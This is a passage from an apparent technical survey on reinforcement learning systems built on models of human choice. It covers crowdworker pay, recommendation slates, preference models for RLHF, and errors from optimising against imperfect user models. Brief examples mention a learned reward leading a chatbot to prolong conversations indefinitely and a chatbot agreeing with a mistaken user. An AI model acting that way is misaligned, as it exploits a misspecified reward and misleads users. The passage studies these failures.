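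4. After the last task, save the whole set of guesses and start again from the first task.

They save 1,000 sets and discard the early ones, which still depend on the random start. A label's score is the share of the remaining sets that agree with it. If a worker answers "yes" and 90% of the remaining sets contain "yes" for that task, the score is 0.9 and the pay is 0.4a + b. They also use these sets to estimate each worker's accuracy and the accuracy A of the final answers.

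The RL system's state consists of the workers' average estimated accuracy in the previous round and the scale it used then. Its action is the new scale, and its reward is

F(A) − η × total pay,

where F(A) is the value of the answers to the company and η sets how much the cost counts. In the experiments, F(A) was A¹⁰ and η was 0.001. Planning ahead can help because workers may change their behaviour after they see what they earned.

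### Why an inflated estimate would corrupt the reward

The system never observes the true accuracy, so any error in the estimate also affects the reward. Hu and colleagues checked the estimates on real labels from a task in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another. They replaced some of the labels with random ones to imitate workers who had stopped trying. When many labels were random, two standard estimation methods were off by as much as 0.45, on an accuracy scale that runs only from 0.5 to 1.

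Suppose all the workers are guessing, so their true accuracy is 0.5, but the estimate is 0.95. The answers are worth 0.5¹⁰ = 0.001, while the system records a value of 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60. It would receive more than half the reward for perfect answers even though the answers are worthless, so it would gain much less by raising pay.

The standard methods estimate the right answers from the workers' accuracy, and the workers' accuracy from those answers. If two workers happen to agree often, the method may rate both as accurate and give their labels more weight. The estimated answers then match their labels even better, which seems to confirm the rating. Hu and colleagues reduce this bias with a prior, a mild starting assumption about how common each answer is, so that a few coincidences have less influence.

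### When does effort pay?

If the scores are accurate, making an effort raises an honest worker's expected pay by a(P_H − 0.5) per label and costs c. It is therefore worthwhile if

a > c / (P_H − 0.5).

In the experiments, effort cost 0.02 and raised accuracy from 0.5 to 0.9, so the threshold was 0.02 / 0.4 = 0.05. With no base payment and a scale of 0.1, a careful label earns 0.04 on average, or 0.02 after the cost of effort. A guess earns nothing on average, and a deliberate lie loses money.

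This result assumes that the other workers are careful and that there are enough of them. Formally, the product of (2P_H)² over all the workers must be at least the number of tasks. With 100 tasks and an accuracy P_H of 0.9, the product is about 34 for three workers and 110 for four, so the company needs at least four.

In the reviews published by NIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer raised two objections to the proofs. First, the proof that the scores are accurate treats workers' accuracy as fixed, although workers choose it, and the proof that workers choose to be careful assumes accurate scores. The argument does show that careful work is each person's best choice if everybody else is already careful, but it does not explain how a group of guessers would start working carefully. Second, the reviewer noted that the system sometimes picks a scale at random, so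 every scale on offer has to exceed the threshold. To ensure this, the company would need to know something about workers' costs and accuracy, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. The scales in the experiments were 0.1, 1, 5 and 10, all above 0.05.

The threshold also rises if workers can get decent answers without effort. *Explaining crowdworker behaviour through computational rationality* (Hedderich and Oulasvirta, 2024) cites a translation project whose researchers suspected about 10% of workers of submitting Google Translate output. If an AI tool labels 80% of tasks correctly without any effort from the worker, effort adds only 0.1 to accuracy, so the scale must exceed 0.2, and a scale of 0.1 no longer works. Workers who use the same tool will also make the same mistakes, and a method that relies on agreement between workers would count these as correct.

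*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) addresses the related problem of how to pay people who make decisions with AI advice. In its theoretical analysis, a standard performance bonus, in this case up to £0.06 for each of 30 decisions, encourages people to rely too much on the advice. The paper's alternative scheme doubles the incentive for independent effort where human judgement adds the most.

### Three kinds of simulated worker

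Hu and colleagues tested their system on three kinds of simulated worker. Ten workers labelled batches of 100 tasks for 28 rounds, so perfect answers at no cost would have scored 28.

- **Rational workers** always do what earns them the most. Since every available scale exceeded 0.05, they always made an effort.
- **Quantal response workers** choose between effort and guessing by the conditional logit. If their utilities are the expected earnings per label, they make an effort 51% of the time at a scale of 0.1, 76% at a scale of 1 and almost always at a scale of 5.
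- **Adaptive workers** start by making an effort on 20% of tasks. After each round they adjust this share according to how much effort and guessing have earned them.

The table compares the learned policy with three benchmarks, each the best of many options the researchers tried in the simulation.

| How the system sets the scale | Rational | Quantal response | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed scale | 27.6 | 21.0 | 11.7 |
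| Best rule based on the accuracy of the answers | 27.6 | 21.0 | 12.3 |
| Best schedule that changes every four rounds | 27.8 | 21.3 | 17.5 |
| Learned policy | 27.2 | 21.0 | 15.7 |

Rational and quantal response workers react to a given scale the same way every round, so changing it gains little. The learned policy did about as well as the best fixed scale, though slightly worse with rational workers.

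When workers adapt, early pay affects their later effort. If guessing earns nothing on average, each round multiplies a worker's odds of making an effort by 1 + u, where u is the pay per label for making an effort minus the cost of that effort. At a pay scale of 0.1, u is 0.02, and the share of tasks on which workers make an effort rises from 20% to only 30% after 28 rounds. At a scale of 10, u is 3.98, and the share reaches 97% after three rounds. These figures assume accurate scores, which is optimistic while most workers are guessing. Paying that much in every round would be very expensive, but the system can start with a high scale and then lower it. Workers will keep making an effort because even the lowest scale makes it worthwhile.

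Unlike a fixed scale, a rule based on accuracy could do this, but the one in the table treated all accuracies above 0.9 alike. If it cut pay as soon as accuracy passed 0.9, the answers would be worth only 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 and workers would improve very slowly from there, which probably explains the rule's low score. The learned policy closed about 70% of the gap between the best fixed scale and the best schedule.

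All of these workers were simulated, and real ones may not follow such simple rules. The reviewer who questioned the proofs also pointed out that real people have more than two levels of effort, and two of the three reviewers asked for experiments with real workers.

Training with real workers would be another obstacle. The policy in the table had trained for 500 episodes of 28 rounds each. The system found a promising policy in fewer than 100 episodes, but that could still mean thousands of rounds. In the simulation, adaptive workers also returned to their original habits at the start of each episode, whereas real workers would remember what they had earned.

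### Workers who mislead the system

Since a higher scale means more pay for the same careful work, workers have a reason to push it up. A worker could label badly whenever the scale is low and well whenever it is high, so that the system learns that only high pay produces good answers. Hu and colleagues prove that a single worker cannot gain from this if

ηMG Σ P_H > [F(1) − F(1 − ψ)] / (1 − γ).

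Here M is the number of tasks, G is the smallest gap between two available scales, and the sum runs over all the other workers. The left side represents how much more the company would pay those workers at a higher scale. The right side is the most quality the company could lose, now and in the future, because of one worker's bad labels, and ψ limits how far one worker can lower the estimated accuracy. If the left side is larger, one worker's bad labels will not cause the system to raise the scale.

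With the numbers from the experiments, the left side is 0.73. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, ψ is about 0.02 and the top of the fraction is 0.18, so the condition holds only if γ is below about 0.75. Even this limit seems too high, because the formula uses G × P_H for the extra pay per label, while the pay rule gives G × (P_H − 0.5). Correcting this lowers the limit on γ to about 0.43, which would make the system quite short-sighted. When the condition does not hold, the proof does not rule out manipulation, though manipulation may still fail.

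A larger workforce makes the corrected condition much easier to meet. With 20 workers, ψ falls to about 0.0001, and the condition holds even for γ = 0.99. Finer control over pay makes it harder to meet, and with ten workers and scales only 0.1 apart, it fails for every γ. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend leaving gaps between the available actions when people might try to manipulate an RL system.

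The proof does not cover workers who act together. If everybody answers "yes" to all 100 tasks, the estimation method rates each of them as 99% accurate. Hu and colleagues defend against this by giving every label a score of 0 when the estimates match this pattern exactly. But by their formula, workers could escape detection by agreeing to answer "no" to one task.

### Evidence from real workers

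*In Crowd Veritas* (2025) surveyed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, Prolific and Toloka about what would encourage them to join new studies with several sessions. Some form of payment was named by 82%. The most popular was payment after each session (32%), while only 2.4% chose penalties for skipping sessions.

Hu and colleagues' pay rule can fine workers. Without a base payment, a label with a score of 0.1 costs the worker 0.4a, where a is the pay scale. A company could avoid most negative payments by adding up each worker's pay over a whole batch. To rule them out for every label, it would need a base payment of a/2. If a is 1, a guesser would then earn 0.5 per label and a careful worker 0.9.

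*Dynamic Reward Design* (2025) studies how to reward someone over time when payments cannot be negative. In its model, the best reward depends only on how many periods in a row the person has worked. But its main example is a firm that wants an employee to come to the office, and attendance is much easier to observe than careful labelling.

With golden questions, whose answers are already known, a system can check workers' accuracy directly instead of estimating it from agreement. In an experiment in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), 90 people on Prolific each answered nine questions, two of them golden, and earned a bonus if they got both golden ones right. Those who did were also more accurate on the other seven. This shows that golden questions can identify good annotators, but not whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone could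 earn it.

Hedderich and Oulasvirta study the worker's side of the problem by using RL to train a simulated worker. They assume that people make the best decisions they can with limited information, a theory called computational rationality. The worker has limited time and chooses among tasks from several employers. For each question, it can answer carefully, answer carelessly, switch tasks, or quit. Careful answers take longer but let the worker enjoy an interesting task. The worker sees what a task pays from the start, but has to try it to find out how interesting and time-consuming it is.

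Without any checks, the simulated worker answered almost every question carelessly and earned 120 units per episode. Hedderich and Oulasvirta then made 10% of the questions "golden" ones with known answers, banned the worker from a task after it got three of these wrong, and added a reputation score that other employers could see. With these checks, the worker answered most questions carefully and earned 49 units. A program that always cheats would have earned very little under the same checks.

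The model reproduced eight patterns that earlier studies had found in real workers. For example, a study of 611 people on Mechanical Turk found that those who received higher pay completed more tasks, and another study found that most groups of workers were less accurate without golden questions and reputation requirements. The model also produced some less obvious results:

- When employers did not share reputations, cheating increased with the number of tasks on offer, because a banned worker could simply move on.
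- Requiring a perfect reputation reduced the number of correct answers, since it excluded honest workers who had made a few mistakes.
- Making a task more interesting attracted more work only when there were checks against cheating.

Hedderich and Oulasvirta checked only whether the model's effects went in the same direction as those in the earlier studies, and did not fit the model to data. Some of the matches follow almost directly from the assumptions. For example, a worker who maximises earnings will give careless answers if they are faster and earn the same pay. The model is therefore more useful for suggesting which rules to test than for calculating how much to pay.

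### Deciding who does which task

A platform can also influence workers through the tasks it shows them. In *An End-to-End Deep RL Framework for Task Arrangement in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, Shan, Mamoulis and colleagues train one neural network to estimate a recommendation's long-term value to workers and another to estimate its value to employers. The first network is rewarded when a worker completes a task, and the second when the quality of a task's results improves. The system ranks tasks by a weighted sum of the two values. It assumes that workers follow the cascade model, reading the list from the top and choosing the first task that interests them.

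One task recommendation system was tested on a year of records from CrowdSpring, a platform for design work such as logos, where an arriving worker could choose from about 57 tasks on average. When the system recommended a single task, it matched the one the worker completed 43.8% of the time, compared with 41.7% for the next-best method and 15.4% for random choice. The rate was 42.3% for a version that ignored which other tasks were available, so part of the improvement came from taking the alternatives into account.

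The test replayed old records, so no worker saw the new recommendations. Shan and colleagues counted a recommendation as a failure if the worker had done something else, even if the worker would have accepted it. They also treated each completed task as one visit, so the test included no workers who left without doing anything.

Workers' skills can change too. *From Novice to Expert* (2026) presents an algorithm that divides a limited budget among workers who improve with practice and then level off. It estimates how fast each worker is improving, detects when they stop, and favours those who offer the most quality for their cost. It can therefore give work to a promising beginner whom a system based only on current accuracy would reject. So far, the evidence comes from simulated workers whose skills follow the assumed pattern.

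For platforms that rely on drivers and couriers, the main problem is often getting someone to accept a job. *Preference-aware compensation policies for crowdsourced on-demand services* (2025) models setting pay as an MDP and assumes that workers accept or decline offers according to a conditional logit model. In simulations based on real ride-hailing data, its method improved performance by 8% when workers had weak preferences about location and by 20% when they had strong ones.

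Such gains can come from learning which workers like a job and paying them less for it. Suppose that a job earns the platform $10 and that a worker accepts an offer of p dollars with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(p − 6)). The best whole-dollar offer is $7, which the worker accepts 73% of the time, for an expected profit of $2.19. A second worker already wants to travel in the direction the job requires, and so treats every offer as if it were $2 higher. The best offer to this worker is $5, which gives the platform an expected profit of $3.66.

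## How does the assumed choice model change what the system does?

In the crowdsourcing simulations, the best way to pay depended on whether workers adapted to what they had earned. We can make the same comparison for recommendations by keeping the items and the reward fixed, changing only the rule by which people choose, and seeing whether the best list changes.

### One catalogue and three kinds of user

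In the SlateQ example, item a has weight 2 and value 0.8, items b₁ and b₂ each have weight 1 and value 1, and picking nothing has weight 1. Under the conditional logit, the best pair is b₁ and b₂, with an expected value of 0.667.

Now suppose that users follow the cascade model, but that each item is as popular on its own as before. Alone on the page, a attracts 2/3 of users and either b item attracts 1/2, so we can use these figures as the acceptance probabilities. A list with b₁ first and a second is then worth

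1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2/3 × 0.8 = 0.767,

while b₁ followed by b₂ is worth 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.75. In second place, a takes no clicks away from b₁, because the users who accept b₁ have already stopped reading. It only catches people who would otherwise leave, and it catches more of them than b₂ would.

Finally, suppose that users follow the logit except that b₁ and b₂ are near-duplicates, like the red and blue buses. Showing both attracts no more people than showing one, so their combined weight is 1 and the pair is worth only 0.5.

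| List shown | Logit users | Cascade users | Users who see b₁ and b₂ as the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₁, then b₂ | 0.667 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| b₁, then a | 0.65 | 0.767 | 0.65 |
| a, then b₁ | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

If the designer assumes a logit choice model, the system shows b₁ and b₂ to everyone. When users actually follow a cascade model, this list loses about 2% of the value of the best list. If b₁ and b₂ are near-duplicates, it loses 23%, because the second item takes up a place on the page but adds little.

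Other weights would give other losses, but this example shows that a wrong model can be nearly harmless or cause a large loss, depending on whether the error changes which items should be shown. A designer could easily miss the problem, because all three kinds of user behave identically when the page contains a single item. To tell them apart, the designer has to show b₁ and b₂ together and check whether 67%, 75% or 50% of users pick something. A designer who can't run that test could show b₁ and then a, which is never more than 2.5% worse than the best list in this example.

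*Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) found a similar pattern in simulations of systems that learn to rank items from clicks while correcting for position. When the simulated users didn't match the assumed model, the estimated effects of position were clearly biased, but the rankings did not always get correspondingly worse. In one simulation, the results depended heavily on which earlier ranking policy had produced the clicks, but much less so once the users matched the model. With a wrong user model, two companies with identical customers could therefore learn different rankings because their old systems had shown different pages.

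Another option is to drop the logit's assumption that the unseen part of utility follows a Gumbel distribution, as *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) does. Its model estimates the distribution from people's choices, and so also how items take clicks from one another. The researchers tested it on a large number of simulated choices per user, to study the errors that remain when data are plentiful but the choice model is wrong.

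### SlateQ with the wrong choice model

Ie and colleagues tested how SlateQ performs when its assumed choice model is wrong. They trained it on the assumption that users follow the logit model, then had the simulated users read down the list from the top. In this version of the cascade model, the chance that a user looks at a document falls by 35% with each place down the list. A user who looks at a document picks it with the probability the logit model gives it.

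The table shows how much each method raised the average return over random slates, with the original users and the new ones. Exact search is the linear program that finds the best slate under the logit.

| Method | Logit users | Cascade users |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, top-k slates | 4.46% | 2.31% |
| SARSA, top-k slates | 5.78% | 4.32% |
| Q-learning, top-k in training and in use | 5.78% | 4.13% |
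| Q-learning, exact search in training, top-k in use | 6.16% | 4.75% |
| Q-learning, exact search in both | 9.67% | 4.82% |

Every version of SlateQ, which plans ahead, still beat the short-sighted system, and Ie and colleagues describe the method as relatively robust. With top-k slates, SARSA beat the short-sighted system by 1.3 percentage points with logit users and 2.0 with cascade users.

Using exact search instead of top-k selection to build the final slates added 3.5 points with logit users but less than 0.1 with cascade users. This makes sense, since the search finds the best slate for logit users and ignores the order of the items. Part of the drop may also be because cascade users look at fewer documents, which leaves any system less to gain from choosing slates carefully.

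The top-k versions of SARSA and Q-learning performed equally well when users followed the logit model, but Q-learning did slightly worse when users followed the cascade model. Ie and colleagues attribute this to Q-learning searching for the best next slate during training, so that it optimises against the wrong choice model thousands of times. SARSA, they say, uses the choice model only when it builds slates for users.

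The mechanism is plausible, but this test is weak evidence for it. The gap is 0.3 points on a return of about 167, and the paper gives no margins of error for the individual results. If optimising against the wrong model in training were the problem, exact search in training should have made it worse, but that version did better than SARSA with the same top-k slates (4.75% against 4.32%). SARSA also relies on the choice model in training, because its updates use the choice probabilities.

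The test also doesn't show how much performance the system lost by assuming the wrong choice model. Measuring that would require a policy trained for cascade users, and Ie and colleagues did not report one. The fall in gain from 9.67% to 4.82% overstates the loss if cascade users are harder to please under any policy. That may be the case, because the short-sighted system's gain also halved.

The error tested was also fairly mild. The new users kept the logit's probabilities for each document and differed only in how far down they looked, which was the mistake that did little harm in the three-item example. These users chose documents by topic alone, so two on the same topic looked identical to them, but the choice rule still counted them as two separate options. The simulation therefore left out the kind of error that caused the 23% loss above.

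### Do people judge rewards or decisions?

In SlateQ, the designer chooses the reward. When a system instead learns the reward from people's preferences, a different assumption about those preferences can change the system's goal.

A common method shows people two short clips of a system's behaviour, called segments, and asks which is better. Most researchers assume that people compare the total reward within each segment, known as its partial return. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives

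P(segment 1 preferred) = σ(total reward 1 − total reward 2),

where σ is the logistic function. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that people instead compare regret. If luck plays no part, a segment's regret is

V*(start) − [total reward + V*(end)],

where V* is the value of a situation to somebody who acts perfectly from then on. The probability of preferring segment 1 is then σ(regret 2 − regret 1).

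A delivery van is five moves from its destination, and each move costs $1. In one segment it makes two moves towards the destination, and in the other, two moves away. Both segments cost $2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. But the second segment leaves the van seven moves from its destination, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, compared with 0 for the first. The regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first segment.

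The assumed choice model also affects what a system can learn. Suppose a customer-service chatbot should finish quickly, so the true reward is −1 for each message, and people compare excerpts of three messages. If we add 2 to every reward, both excerpts gain 6 points and the predicted preferences stay the same, so a system that assumes partial return cannot tell the two rewards apart. But with a reward of +1 per message, the best policy is to keep the customer talking forever. Knox and colleagues describe the same failure in a simple navigation task and report that it caused serious trouble in their experiments. The regret model predicts different preferences for the two rewards, because moving towards the end of the conversation is the right decision only when each message has a negative reward.

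Risky decisions can cause a similar problem. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a gamble has an even chance of winning some prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. People who compare outcomes and never make mistakes will always rank winning above the safe action and the safe action above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. People who judge decisions will rank the gamble above the safe action when the prize is 11, even if they saw it lose, so their preferences reveal whether the gamble is worthwhile.

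Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, preferences based on regret always contain enough information to recover the best policies, while preferences based on partial return sometimes don't. The proof assumes hypothetical people who follow each model exactly, so it doesn't establish whether real people judge by regret.

Researchers asked people on Mechanical Turk to compare segments from a delivery game. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and each move had a small cost. Removing participants who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these preferences better, with an average error of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. In other words, the regret model typically gave people's actual answers a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for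 partial return and 50% for guessing. Both models left most of the variation unexplained, but the regret model improved on guessing by nearly twice as much as partial return did.

The effect on the learned policies depended on the amount of data. Knox and colleagues split the preferences into sets of different sizes and learned a reward from each. With sets of about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often than the partial-return model. With about 180 or more, both models always did, although the regret model usually did slightly better. In this game, more data made up for most of the error in the assumption. The researchers had also collected part of the data specifically to help the partial-return model, which did worse than random behaviour without it.

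The participants had learned the game's rewards in dollars and practised playing it, unlike somebody comparing two unfamiliar shopping assistants. *SP3O* (2026) objects that the regret model requires people to estimate how good each action is compared with the best one, which could fail in more complicated environments. It proposes a model in between the two. The regret model is also harder to use, because V* changes with every candidate reward. Knox and colleagues approximated V* with the values of a fixed set of policies.

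The choice between these models makes no difference when chance plays no part and two segments start in the same situation and run to the end of the task, because both models then predict the same preferences. A designer who is unsure how people judge could therefore ask them to compare complete sessions rather than excerpts. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* also cites a proof that the main method for fine-tuning language models on human preferences follows from either assumption.

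### Advice that people are reluctant to reject

Recommender systems normally treat a recommendation as information, or as one more option on the page. But people may also dislike going against advice, especially if they expect blame when things go wrong. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) work out how an algorithm should advise such people. Their examples are judges deciding whether to release a defendant and doctors deciding whether to order a test.

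The person chooses between a safe and a risky option. Playing safe when the risky option would have gone well costs c₁, and taking the risky option when it goes badly costs c₂. If the algorithm had recommended the safe option, the second mistake feels worse by an extra amount Δ. After a safe recommendation, the person therefore takes the risky option only if the probability of a bad outcome is at most

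c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ).

With c₁ = c₂ = 1, someone who treats the recommendation purely as information accepts a risk of up to 50%. With Δ = 2, the limit falls to 25%, and the person ignores good private reasons for taking the risk, such as what a judge learned from talking to the defendant.

In a simple case from McLaughlin and Spiess, the person and the algorithm each see a different random number between 0 and 1, and the risky option goes badly if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. With the costs above, this case gives the following average losses, which leave out the extra cost Δ because it represents blame rather than harm.

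| What the algorithm tells the person | Advice only informs (Δ = 0) | Reluctance to deviate (Δ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| "Safe" or "risky", each half the time | 0.125 | 0.141 |
| "Safe" or "risky", with the best cut-off | 0.125 | 0.139 |
| "Safe", "risky" or "don't know", with the best cut-offs | 0.083 | 0.089 |

If people are reluctant to deviate from the algorithm's recommendations, it should recommend the safe option less often, in 44% of cases instead of 50%. But this change recovers only about a ninth of the loss caused by their reluctance. Letting the algorithm say "don't know" helps much more, mostly because a third message can convey more information. This also helps people who feel no reluctance, but by less (0.042, compared with 0.050 for reluctant people).

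Changing the assumption can also reverse a design decision. Suppose the algorithm normally gives a precise risk score, which people read as an implied recommendation. Hiding the score can never help somebody who uses it only as information, but hiding scores near the middle of the range can lead to better decisions by somebody who is reluctant to go against the recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that in some situations every possible recommendation policy does worse than giving no advice. However, their result about recommending the safe option less often holds only for small amounts of reluctance and under some technical conditions.

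Their paper is purely theoretical, but there is evidence that recommendations can affect decisions in this way. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases and not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright considers this consistent with recommendations changing the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who releases a defendant on the algorithm's advice has some protection from criticism if the defendant commits a crime.

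But people do not always defer to algorithms. In the experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants competed as sellers, and some received price recommendations that would have kept prices high if everyone had followed them. Many participants often set a different price, which was more often lower than higher. The paper suggests that they may have distrusted the algorithm, but undercutting a rival can also be profitable. Ordinary shoppers differ from both groups because they face neither an audit nor a competitor. A designer would have to measure how shoppers react to advice before deciding whether to give them less of it.

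### Prospect theory in competitive games

In the examples above, the system serves the person whose choices it models, or at least shares some of that person's goals. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) instead simulates people and AI systems with competing interests, such as traders on opposite sides of a market.

The simulations use seven games in which two players each choose between two actions for 50,000 rounds. The simulated AI system uses Q-learning to maximise its average payoff. One kind of simulated person also uses Q-learning, but applies prospect theory to the learned values before choosing, using Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates. Another knows the payoffs from the start and chooses the action that looks best, assuming the opponent will make its best reply. The reference point for gains and losses is a running average of the player's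 own payoffs, a running average of the opponent's payoffs, or the payoff the player expects.

In the prisoner's dilemma, changing the assumption made little difference, and almost every pairing ended in mutual defection. Defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating whatever the other player does, and loss aversion does not change which payoff is larger.

Matching pennies is more sensitive to the assumed choice model, because neither action is better in general. One player wins if both choose the same side of a coin, and the other wins if they choose different sides. Standard theory predicts that both will choose each side half the time. When players could remember the last two rounds, some of the prospect-theory learners chose one side up to nine times as often as the other. Yet the two players earned about the same in every pairing but one, in which the AI system earned 10% more than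 its opponent. Waldner and colleagues explain that against an opponent who chooses each side half the time, any mixture of actions has the same average payoff. A large change in a player's policy can therefore leave its average payoff unchanged, at least until the opponent learns to exploit it.

In another game, named after the economist Jack Ochs, the first player's attitude to risk can change how the opponent behaves. The first player earns 4 if both players choose the first action, 1 if both choose the second, and nothing otherwise. The second player earns 1 whenever the choices differ. If the first player cares only about average payoffs, both actions are equally attractive when the second player chooses the first action 20% of the time, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. With the 1992 estimates and a reference point of 0, they are equally attractive at about 12%, because the first player gives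 too much weight to the small chance of winning 4. In equilibrium, the second player therefore chooses the first action less often, since otherwise the first player would always choose it.

Some pairings in the simulation settled near 10%, but others stayed near 50%. With two of the three reference points, prospect theory changed nearly half of the simulated person's decisions in this game. In repeated matching pennies, it changed less than 10% of decisions.

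Prospect-theory learners were at a disadvantage in a coordination game where the players earned something only if they chose the same action, but each preferred a different one. In the version without memory, with a running average of past payoffs as the reference point, the simulated person gave in to the AI system about 90% of the time. The person held out for the other action about 10% of the time and earned nothing in those rounds. Waldner and colleagues think that the learned values were so far above the reference point that the difference between those values seemed small. The program may have added to the effect, because it makes players choose partly at random when two values differ by less than 0.1.

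Across the seven games, neither type of player had a consistent advantage, and some odd results had nothing to do with prospect theory. In a game designed to cause problems for players with prospect-theory preferences, two AI systems that maximised their payoffs also failed to reach the predicted equilibrium. No people took part, and Waldner and colleagues do not present the model as a prediction of how people would behave. Their comparison of average payoffs treats a gain and a loss of the same size as cancelling out, but a person with these preferences would feel worse off after winning and losing the same amount. Equal payoffs therefore do not mean that the change of assumption made no difference to that person.

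## What goes wrong when a system optimises against an imperfect user model?

A user model can predict behaviour well on average and still mislead a system that learns from it. Average accuracy mostly reflects the situations that are common in the test data. An RL system searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward, and an action can score highly either because people like it or because the model overrates it. A more thorough search finds more actions of both kinds.

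*EVOL* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) describes a system that chooses which topics a student should practise and in what order, using a simulator that predicts how practice changes what the student knows. There are about 10⁴⁵ ways to arrange 20 topics out of 189, and an evolutionary search keeps the sequences with the best simulated results. Retrained versions of the simulator were almost equally accurate, with an AUC of 0.700 to 0.708. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen incorrect one.) But the versions differed on individual students, with a rank correlation of 0.62, and some policies did much worse with a simulator other than the one used to train them.

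One rule in this simulator would be easy to exploit. A simulated student answers correctly whenever the predicted chance is above 50%. A real student with a 51% chance would fail about half the time, but the simulated one never does. The search could therefore favour topics where the predicted chance is just above 50%, because the simulator overrates students most there. Bang and colleagues kept the rule so that they could compare their method fairly with earlier ones.

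### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose a shop shows each of its products to 225 shoppers, and every product has the same true 10% chance of selling. The estimated rates will differ by luck, with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 225) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. The shop then promotes the product with the highest estimate.

| Products compared | Average estimate for the winner | True rate |
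|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 13.1% | 10% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 16.5% | 10% |

Picking the product with the highest estimate causes an error called the selection effect, even though each estimate is unbiased. The error grows with the number of products, although the estimates are no less accurate.

Real products differ, so searching does some good. If true sales rates vary between products with a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner among 1,000 has an estimated rate of 17.2% and a true rate of about 11.4%. Only a fifth of its apparent advantage is real, because true differences account for 1 of the 5 units of variance in the estimates and estimation error accounts for the other 4.

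The effect is worse when the shop has more data on some products than others. Suppose again that everything sells at 10%, but the shop has shown 500 products to 900 people each and another 500 to only 56 people each. The standard errors are 1 and 4 percentage points. The best-looking product in the first group appears to sell at 13% and the best-looking one in the second at about 22%, so the shop will almost always promote a product it knows little about.

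*DARLR* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in recommenders that learn from a fixed user model. Training favours items the model overestimates, which then disappoint users, and neglects those it underestimates. This selection effect can also occur inside a learning algorithm. Q-learning, for example, searches for the best next slate at every update, and it did slightly worse than SARSA when the choice model was wrong.

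More data reduces errors caused by chance, but not errors caused by a misspecified model. For example, a conditional logit that treats near-duplicate products as separate attractions will overrate lists of them, however many sales the shop records.

### How errors build up over time

A system that plans ahead uses its predictions repeatedly, so a small error at each step can add up. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far a policy's value in a model can be from its value in reality. It uses two measures of error:

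- **ε_R** is the largest error in the expected reward in any situation.
- **ε_T** is the largest error in the probabilities of the next state. To calculate it for one situation, we add up the differences between the model's probability and the true one over all possible next states. If the model puts 5% of the probability on the wrong state, one probability is 0.05 too high and another 0.05 too low, so ε_T = 0.1.

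If rewards are between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The lemma states that the error in a policy's value is at most

ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

With γ = 0.9, the highest possible value is 10. A reward error of 0.05 on its own can change a policy's value by at most 0.5. Misplacing 5% of the probability can change it by up to 0.9 × 0.1 / (2 × 0.01) = 4.5. The second bound is larger because a mistake about where the user goes next affects the rewards at every later step.

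Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that even this worst case is too pessimistic. The original proof allows the model to misplace another 5% of the total probability at every step, which would add up to more than 100% after 20 steps. But probability that is already in the wrong place cannot go wrong a second time. At least 0.95²⁰ = 36% of it is still in the right place after 20 steps. They prove that the true maximum is

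1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

| Discount factor | Highest possible value | Original limit on the error | True maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 495 | 83 |

The table assumes that the model misplaces 5% of the probability and makes no error about rewards. For a far-sighted system, that 5% error alone can make a policy's predicted value almost meaningless.

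The error reaches its maximum in the following case. A subscriber is worth 1 per visit. In the model, subscribers never leave, so each is worth 10. In reality, 5% of them leave for good after every visit, so each is worth only 6.9. The error is so large because it goes in the same direction at every step, the loss is permanent, and the subscriber moves from the highest reward to the lowest. Most errors are less harmful. If half of those who had left came back at each later step, the model would be wrong by only 0.8.

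The limit applies to any fixed policy. A system that picks the policy with the highest predicted value can fall short of the best policy by up to twice the limit, because the model may overestimate the value of the chosen policy and underestimate that of the best one.

In practice, test data also cannot reveal ε_T, because it is the largest error in any situation, including pages that no user has ever seen. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma that uses the average error on the recorded data instead. This version adds a term that grows as the new policy departs from the one that produced the records, so accuracy on those records guarantees less when a system changes more of what people see.

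### Wrong models that keep looking right

When a live system overrates a product, it shows the product, records poor sales and lowers the estimate. But it may never show a product it underrates, so nothing corrects that estimate. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies how a misspecified model can make such errors permanent. Its example is a chatbot that can either agree with a mistaken user or correct them, but the mathematics also fits a video site.

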